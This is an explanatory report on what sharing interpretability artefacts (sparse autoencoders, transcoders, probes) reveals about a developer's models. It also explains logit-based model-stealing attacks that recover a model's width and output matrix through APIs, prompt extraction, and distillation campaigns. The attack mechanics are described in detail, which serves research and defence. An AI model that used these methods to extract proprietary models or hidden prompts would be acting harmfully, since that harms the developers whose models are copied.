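# What sharing interpretability tools and findings reveals about a developer's models

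## What interpretability research produces and what a developer may want to keep private

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Developers design the process by which a large language model learns, but that process produces billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour, and predicting how they will act in situations nobody has tried. It also lists better training, better network design and better inference (the running of a finished model). The same research might therefore serve both safety and commerce, and a developer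 that publishes it also gives it to competitors, including those in rival states. What a competitor could learn depends on what the published files and papers contain.

### From text to logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some normalisation steps, layer ℓ computes

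$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and seems to do much of the factual recall. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer an activation and the running sum the residual stream. Because every layer only adds to this sum, they can split the final vector into the contributions of each part, which makes transformers unusually convenient to study.

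After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this matrix as having *d* rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The multiplication produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, so a long list of logits depends on a much shorter list of *d* numbers. Some forms of model stealing, the recovery of a private model's properties by querying it, exploit this bottleneck.

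### The sparse autoencoder

Most of the *d* numbers in an activation do not each stand for one concept. The usual explanation, superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and that this works because only a few concepts are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

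Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained early examples on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who work mostly at Alibaba, give the equations in what is now the common form. For an activation *h*, an encoder computes a list *z* of *m* numbers, with *m* much larger than *d*, and a decoder uses *z* to build an approximation *ĥ*:

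$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here σ is typically the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one direction in the dictionary, a feature, and each entry of *z* gives the strength of one feature at this token. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors, while the language model itself stays fixed, so as to minimise

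$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of *z*, which penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how training balances reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty. The model has width *d* = 2, and its SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). At one token, the model's activation is (3.08, 3.94). The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases −1, −1 and 0, so it computes −1.86, −0.14 and 5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives *z* = (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and returns (3, 4). The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01 and the penalty at λ = 0.1 is 0.5, for a loss of 0.51. The SAE could have reconstructed the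 activation perfectly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with *z* = (3.08, 3.94, 0), but the penalty alone would have been about 0.70. Training therefore favours the single direction, even though its reconstruction is slightly off. If that feature fires on the names of rivers, the researcher has some evidence that the model represents river names along (0.6, 0.8).

Newer versions enforce sparsity differently. A top-*k* SAE keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. The matrices have the same shape in all these versions. That shape matters for secrecy because each decoder direction is exactly *d* numbers long.

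### Transcoders, graphs, probes and steering vectors

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder addresses that gap. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$h^{\mathrm{out}} \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

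Dunefsky and colleagues, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), trained transcoders on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs. A transcoder may also resemble the model's weights more closely than its makers intended. Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that, in late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features closely matched single neurons of the original MLP. If the same holds for models whose weights are private, a transcoder trained on one would contain rough copies of some of those weights.

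A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea: a feature in one layer can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and of every later one. A full set for a model with *L* layers has *L* encoders and *L*(*L* + 1)/2 decoders, which for an 18-layer model makes 18 and 171. Researchers at Anthropic use such sets to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others, and the output, on a given prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure. The researchers swap the model's MLPs for the transcoder's imitations, hold the attention patterns and normalisation values fixed as they were on the original run, and add correction terms so that the activations match the original exactly. They then compute the strength of each arrow, from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t*, as

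$$A_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \,(w^{\mathrm{in}}_t)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, w^{\mathrm{out}}_{s,\ell}.$$

The formula multiplies the strength of the source feature by the direction the feature writes at layer ℓ, uses the matrix *J* to carry the result forward to where the target feature takes its input, measures how far it lines up with the direction the target responds to, and sums over the layers. The corrections matter a lot. When researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model without them, the top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. An attribution graph thus describes an approximation of the model, and anyone who obtained the transcoders alone would have a rather poor copy of it.

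A probe is much simpler. It is a classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from an activation, often using only a weighted sum of the *d* numbers. Researchers need labelled examples to train it, so they have to know in advance what they are looking for. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. For some purposes, presence is enough. For example, Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes detected the triggered state of deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 99% (AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, and 100% is perfect).

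A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when it is added to the model's activations. One common way to compute the vector $v$ is to subtract the average activation on examples of unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of wanted behaviour. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs, $h + \alpha v$, pushes its output towards the wanted behaviour. The direction can also come from an SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Anthropic researchers found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

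### The page that accompanies a feature

A feature is a list of numbers without a name. Researchers find out what it responds to by running a large body of text through the model and keeping the excerpts on which the feature is strongest. Public sites such as Neuronpedia show these top-activating examples on a page for each feature, usually under a short label. In a table by Peng and colleagues, the examples for a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" include English phrases about Constantinople and French and Spanish ones about the eastern empire and its emperor, which suggests that the feature responds to the subject rather than to any particular word.

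A feature's label is a guess, usually made by a language model. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from sample excerpts, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's strength on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero.

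The excerpts come from whatever text the researchers chose to run, and the features also depend partly on that choice. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. A feature page therefore reflects both the model and the choice of corpus. When the corpus is the developer's private training data, the excerpts are pieces of that data.

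### Four things a developer can share

Publishing interpretability research can mean releasing a method or its code. Cunningham and colleagues put their code online. It describes a technique rather than any particular model, and anyone can run it on a model whose activations they can record.

Sharing interpretability work can also mean releasing artefacts, the files and tools that the work produces, such as SAE weights, probes or tables of labelled features. Many of these come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. An outsider could in principle have made either one, at some expense.

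A researcher must record a model's activations to train an SAE on it, and a developer that offers its model only through an interface does not normally expose them. SAEs and other artefacts trained on a closed model therefore have to come from the developer or someone it has given access, and they contain measurements that nobody else could take.

Lastly, a developer can publish written findings about a closed model while keeping all its files private. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding about GPT-4: when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Because this is a ratio, readers cannot work out from it how much compute was used to train GPT-4. Barez and colleagues quote a similar finding about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a technique that translates activations into the words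 they make the model more likely to produce, the most informative layers lie at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which does not reveal how many layers the model has.

### What might leak, and how to tell

A competitor might want four kinds of information. The first is architecture and scale, meaning the width, the number of layers, the parameter count and the type of attention. Makers of open-weight models release these details with the weights, so anyone can check that Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention or that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts (a design that activates only part of the network for each token). The second is training data, meaning which texts were used and in what proportions and languages. The third is efficiency insights, which are ways to get the same ability from less computation or memory. A rival short of chips would presumably value these most. The fourth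 is capability level, or what the model can do, including abilities that are not obvious from its public behaviour.

Leakage is what a recipient learns about a model from shared interpretability work and could not have learned from downloadable weights, the developer's own reports, or queries to the public interface. For example, Cunningham and colleagues state that activations in Pythia-410M are 1,024 numbers long. This is not leakage, because anyone can get the figure from the model's public weights. Stating the activation length of a closed model would be leakage, unless outsiders had already extracted it.

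By this test, an open-weight model's artefacts reveal almost nothing about its architecture, but they can reveal something about its training data, which developers often keep private even when they release the weights. He and colleagues note that Qwen-Scope, another set of SAEs for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, relied on Qwen3's proprietary pretraining data, whereas they trained their own SAEs on a public dataset.

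A general insight into how models work can help a rival without revealing any developer's secrets. Suppose researchers studying a small open model discover how transformers copy a pattern from earlier in a text, and the discovery suggests a better architecture that a rival can use. The rival's gain is a capability externality, an unintended increase in what AI systems can do that results from safety research. The gain would be the same whether the model studied was open or secret.

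How well a finding about one model applies to another depends on how similar the models are internally. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, with the same attention patterns and circuits recurring across models. The stronger claim, that their internal representations also converge, rests on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. A rival would therefore probably find a description of an algorithm more useful than the coordinates of a feature in another developer's model.

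## What outsiders can extract through a public interface

Most developers that keep a model's weights private let customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which software can use to send prompts and receive the model's text. Some APIs also return numbers showing how strongly the model favoured each token. A rival can usually get the same access as any other customer, so whatever it can work out from the replies is not leakage from interpretability work. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that outsiders could learn more from these numbers than developers had probably intended.

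### Why logits reveal a model's width

People were copying models through their interfaces before large language models existed. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, the earliest attacks on language models imitated commercial translation systems and APIs built on BERT, an older Google model. The attackers trained their own models to give similar answers. Other researchers had recovered exact parameters, but only from small, simple networks, and their methods needed tiny adjustments to the input, which are impractical with text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) present an attack that starts from the model's output end and is, by their account, the first to extract precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

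If *W* is the unembedding matrix, arranged with one row per token, and *g*(*p*) is the final hidden vector for a prompt *p*, then the logits are

$$z(p) = W\,g(p).$$

Because *g*(*p*) has only *d* numbers, all the logit vectors a model can produce lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, which has one dimension for each token in the vocabulary (about 100,000 for GPT-4).

An invented model has width 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and an output matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden vector (3, 1) gives the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), and (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 3, 0). A third prompt produces the hidden vector (5, 0) and the logits (5, 0, 5, 10). An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is twice the first minus the second. Every further list would also be a combination of the first two, so the outsider concludes that the width is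 2.

Carlini and colleagues state this as a lemma. Collect the logit vectors for *n* prompts as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and let *H* be the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, which the attacker cannot see. Then

$$\operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d, \qquad \text{with equality if } \operatorname{rank}(W) = \operatorname{rank}(H) = d,$$

where the rank is the largest number of columns that one can pick out so that none of them is a mixture of the others. The proof takes one line: *Q* = *WH*, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. The two conditions for equality nearly always hold in practice once the attacker has sent more than *d* varied prompts. So the attacker keeps sending random prompts until new replies stop adding anything, and counts.

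Rounding errors complicate the counting because they stop real logit vectors from being exact mixtures of one another. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the collected vectors spread in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values stopped growing with more than 2,048 prompts, and the automatic count came to 2,047. On five of the six open models tested, including one with 65 billion parameters, the count differed from the true width by at most one.

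The sixth model was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but the attack gave a count of 757. The researchers examined the model's final activations directly and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the usual low numerical precision. At higher precision, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were far weaker than the others. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than its designers chose.

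The same calculation also recovers the output matrix *W* in scrambled form, as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. More queries would not remove the scrambling, because the developer could rotate every hidden vector in the model and adjust each layer to compensate, which would change *W* but leave every reply exactly the same. Developers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits. In principle this could help an attacker find the true matrix, since few choices of *G* would produce such coarse numbers, but the search is intractable in general.

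### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias", a number that makes a chosen token more or less likely. A customer could add a large enough bias to an unlikely token for it to appear among those returned, read its log-probability and subtract the bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the complete list of logits, apart from a shared constant that does not affect the probabilities.

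With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models that the company was offering on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

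OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers extracted the full matrices of ada and babbage for under $20 in total and compared them with the real ones. They did not extract the other three matrices, for security reasons. Later work often repeats the figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it applies only to the cheaper of the two versions.

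The logits also revealed a smaller design choice, the method the model uses to normalise the hidden vector just before the output matrix. This is usually either LayerNorm, which first subtracts the vector's average, or RMSNorm, which does not. Subtracting the average removes one dimension. LayerNorm then normally adds a constant vector that hides the loss, but an attacker can cancel the constant by subtracting the mean of all the collected logit vectors. If the measured number of dimensions then drops by one, the model uses LayerNorm. The test gave the right answer for ada and babbage.

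The attack recovers only a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its output matrix has about 131 million entries, less than 2% of its parameters. The attack works on that matrix because the model's last step is just a matrix multiplication. Every earlier layer includes nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to any of those layers. The attack also did not reveal the number of layers, the attention design or the training data.

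A model's width gives a rival a rough idea of its size, since wider models tend to have more parameters, but there were already cruder ways to estimate it. For example, people had estimated the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of published models of known size.

### A second measurement and the signature of a model

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from its 0125 version. They found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted replies can only raise the measured width. About 500 corrupted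 replies would explain the difference.

The guess that the width is 4,096, a power of two, is less certain than the measurement behind it. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and neither are two of the four widths in the LLaMA family. Finlayson and colleagues then use the width of 4,096 to estimate about 7 billion parameters, which is less certain still. The estimate relies on the proportions of known models, and they point out that a mixture-of-experts model could have far more parameters in total. A released SAE would reveal the width directly, because the number of entries in each decoder direction equals the width.

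Finlayson and colleagues also found a use for the *d*-dimensional slice itself. Its position depends on the exact values in the output matrix, so it works as a signature. They took one output from a small Pythia model at a particular moment in its training and compared it with the slices of many saved versions. It fitted only the version that had produced it. An outsider who records a closed model's signature can therefore learn something about later updates:

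- If the logits for a fixed prompt change and the signature does not, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the signature changes completely, the developer has probably retrained the whole model.
- A change confined to a few dimensions would suggest LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning, although the researchers left the detection method for future work.

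This technique was proposed as a way for customers to hold developers to account. It could also show whether a company is secretly selling someone else's open model. A rival could use it to follow a competitor's release cycle, but not to learn what the developer did to improve the model.

Neither group thought the stolen information was worth much to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and were more concerned that later attacks might go further. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width would not help a rival improve its own model. This seems right, since the width is a single number that designers choose from a fairly narrow range. It also suggests that a developer should expect little harm from releasing a file that shows the width.

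### What developers changed and what interfaces still expose

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack before publishing it, and both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper does not specify what each company changed, but it lists possible defenses. A developer can remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens. It can refuse queries that combine a bias with a request for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can also add noise to the logits or attach false dimensions to the last layer. The researchers demonstrated the latter by making GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. Several of these defenses make the API less useful to honest customers, who use logit bias, for instance, to keep a model's output within a required format.

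If a developer hides only the log-probabilities, an attacker can still recover them, but more slowly. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a complete list of probabilities takes about 20,000 API calls with log-probabilities and 800,000 without. Recording the whole signature would cost about $410 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. A large company could easily afford either, but the second would take more than three billion calls, which a developer ought to notice. Finding only the width takes far fewer calls, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the model's width.

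Accounts of current interfaces differ somewhat. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's API as still offering both a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which is enough to slowly reconstruct a model's next-token probabilities. The paper used such probabilities to recover hidden prompts. A year later, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reported that major models no longer accept the queries used in the 2024 attack. Both could be correct, since developers may have restricted their APIs in between, or blocked the fast method before the slow one. The 2026 paper still treats a model's width as worth protecting, and proposes small changes to the logits that would prevent attackers from measuring it. *From Models to Services* uses the 2024 attack on OpenAI's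 older models as its example of exact parameter extraction.

The numbers that APIs do return carry other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes on the highest logits of models with 33 to 41 layers to predict properties of the input that the prompt had not asked about. The probes beat chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. They did worse with only what a standard API shows, but could still predict many of the properties. A few output numbers can therefore reveal some of what the model represents internally, although in this case the information is about the user's input and not the developer's design.

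Ordinary text also reveals some information. *From Models to Services* reports that simple questions reliably extract system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, even from commercial products. Anyone with access can also test what a model can do, so a developer that sells access can hide little about the abilities that show up in normal use.

### Copying behaviour instead of parameters

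A company can improve its model without a competitor's weights by collecting the competitor's answers and training on them, which is the usual form of distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the terms of service of most leading closed models forbid customers from distilling them. In 2026, two American developers accused Chinese companies of doing so on a very large scale.

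OpenAI made its accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee gives the memo's title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies had moved from collecting models' written reasoning to longer processes, in which they generate synthetic data, clean it and then train on preferences between answers.

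Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, which Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes. It made further accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to 10 September. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and all the counts are Anthropic's own.

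| Company accused | February post | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | – | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | named, among seven companies |
| Alibaba | – | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

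The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping dates, so they cannot be added together. They suggest growth, from about 640,000 exchanges a day over the first period to about 1.6 million over the second.

The US government has backed the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House warning on 23 April. In September the NSA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of those companies' development strategy.

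The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. On 9 September, after the advisory came out, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

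The companies have said less. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted in February that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations, and that CNN had asked all three companies in Anthropic's post for a response. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. They quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic's September report also named. Tian called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Critics also point out that American developers face similar complaints. For example, music publishers are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

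Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it has published too little for outsiders to check the attributions. It also has an interest in the claims being accepted, since it uses the same post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Large-scale collection seems likely to have taken place, given that OpenAI and three US agencies make similar claims. How much the accused companies benefited is much harder to judge. Anthropic states that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges cannot establish this. Testing it would require comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers.

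According to the February post, the companies allegedly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, tool use, computer use, reasoning, and grading other models' answers, rather than facts about how Anthropic built it. Infobae adds that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba fine-tuned three versions of its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning and also used Claude to help with its own training infrastructure and its research on model architecture. A competitor that uses Claude for this kind of engineering work might gain efficiency methods without learning any of Anthropic's.

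Carlini and colleagues asked in 2024 whether stealing parameters was a greater threat to developers than distillation. Evidence since then suggests that distillation is a much greater threat. It needs only text, which a developer cannot stop returning, whereas extracting parameters depended on optional features that developers could restrict. Distillation can also use a teacher model's internal signals, but ordinary public interfaces don't supply them.

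## What released files show about architecture and scale

Anyone who has an SAE for a model can read the model's width from the size of a matrix, whereas an attacker with only API access needs thousands of prompts and some linear algebra. The three best-known studies of closed models were published without SAE or transcoder weights, so most of what follows is deduced from the equations. These deductions can be checked against open-weight models, whose dimensions are public.

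### What each kind of file gives away

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard shapes of the matrices in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a model of width *d* and an SAE with *n* features, the encoder is an *n* × *d* matrix and the decoder a *d* × *n* matrix. Researchers choose *n*, but *d* has to match the model, so the shape of either matrix reveals the model's width. Someone who knows the number of features may be able to work out the width from the file size alone. For example, an SAE with 1,048,576 features and a width of 4,096 contains about 8.6 billion numbers, and dividing that total by twice the number of features gives the width.

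The table lists what each artefact would disclose if a developer trained it on a closed model and released it unaltered.

| Artefact | Width | Depth | What else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | exact | a minimum, if the file name includes a layer number | the component it reads from |
| SAEs for every layer | exact | exact | the components in each layer |
| Transcoder for one layer | exact | a minimum, as for one SAE | an approximation of what that layer's MLP computes |
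| Cross-layer transcoder | exact | exact or nearly so | approximations of all the MLPs |
| Linear probe or steering vector | exact | a minimum, as for one SAE | a property the developer monitors or adjusts |
| Attribution graph | none | only if the features carry layer numbers | which features influence which |
| Feature labels and excerpts | none | none | the text each feature responds to |

A linear probe is a single vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, usually with an offset. For a model of width 4,096, it fits in about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. Sharing a probe, such as one for detecting deceptive answers, would still disclose the width as surely as releasing a huge SAE.

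Working out a model's depth takes more files, because a set that covers only some of the layers gives a minimum. For example, He and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. From those SAEs alone, an outsider could tell only that the model has at least nine. A cross-layer transcoder normally has as many layers as the model. However, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one with only 17 layers, trained on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic that has no MLP in its first layer, so counting the transcoder's layers would underestimate the model's depth by one.

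Where an SAE attaches can reveal other dimensions of the model. He et al. attach theirs to the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, which all have length *d*. An SAE attached to the neurons inside an MLP would instead reveal the MLP's inner width, often about four times *d*. One attached to the attention heads before their results are combined would reveal the number of heads multiplied by the size of each head. The names of these components are already well known for a standard transformer, but they would matter more if a developer had added a component that competitors didn't know about.

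Transcoders are the most revealing files in the table, because they approximate part of the model's computation as well as showing its dimensions. The approximation is fairly rough. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku (0% would be a perfect match). To produce text with a transcoder, the researchers also had to use the original model's attention layers, which are not in the transcoder file.

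The values inside an SAE also reflect the model's design. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared features with the matrices that a model uses to read and write tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for both jobs, features that matched a coherent group of tokens were common in early and late layers and rarer in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, matches with output tokens rose from near zero to over 50% at the last layer, while matches with input tokens started high and fell. An SAE could in principle show which of the two designs a model uses, but only to someone who has the model's own token matrices. The output matrix that Carlini and colleagues extracted through OpenAI's API would not be enough, because the extracted version is scrambled.

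An outsider might also try to judge a model's size from how hard its internal activity is to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active features, larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. The two errors above fit this pattern if Haiku is larger than the 18-layer model, as seems likely. An outsider can't work out a parameter count from them, though, because the transcoders also differed in size and sparsity, with about 88 features active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku.

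### The open-weight releases

According to He and colleagues, Gemma Scope was the first large open release, with SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2. Llama Scope came next, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the largest release of 2026 for Alibaba's models, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models with nominal sizes from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has an SAE, and each SAE has between about 32,000 and 131,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. He and colleagues' suite covers Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they promised in their paper to release the weights within months.

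Other researchers routinely use these files. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the reconstruction error of 44 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 release, and of six more from Qwen-Scope.

None of these suites discloses much about architecture, because the models' weights are downloadable and anyone running them must already know the width, the number of layers and so on. Even the more detailed observations that come with the SAEs are usually ones an outsider could have made. For example, the Qwen Team reports that extremely large activations are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Anyone with the weights can see this by running text through the models.

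### From width and depth to a parameter count

Width and depth together give a rough estimate of a model's size. In a standard transformer, the attention part of a layer has four *d* × *d* matrices. The MLP has two more, one that expands the vector to 4*d* numbers and one that shrinks it back, for another 8*d*² parameters. With *L* layers, and leaving out the token matrices and some small terms,

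$$N \approx L\,(4d^2 + 8d^2) = 12\,L\,d^2.$$

For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, *d*² is about 16.8 million, and *N* is 12 × 32 × 16.8 million, or 6.4 billion.

*Qwen-Scope* lists each model's width and depth, so the formula is easy to test. The table compares the formula's estimates with the sizes in the models' names, in billions of parameters.

| Model | Layers | Width | Estimate | Nominal size |
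|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 20.1 | 27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 2.4 | 30 (about 3 active) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 35 (about 3 active) |

For the five dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the estimates are 9% to 40% too low. Part of the gap comes from the token matrices, which take up a larger share of a small model, and part from departures from the standard layer. An outsider would still get the right order of magnitude.

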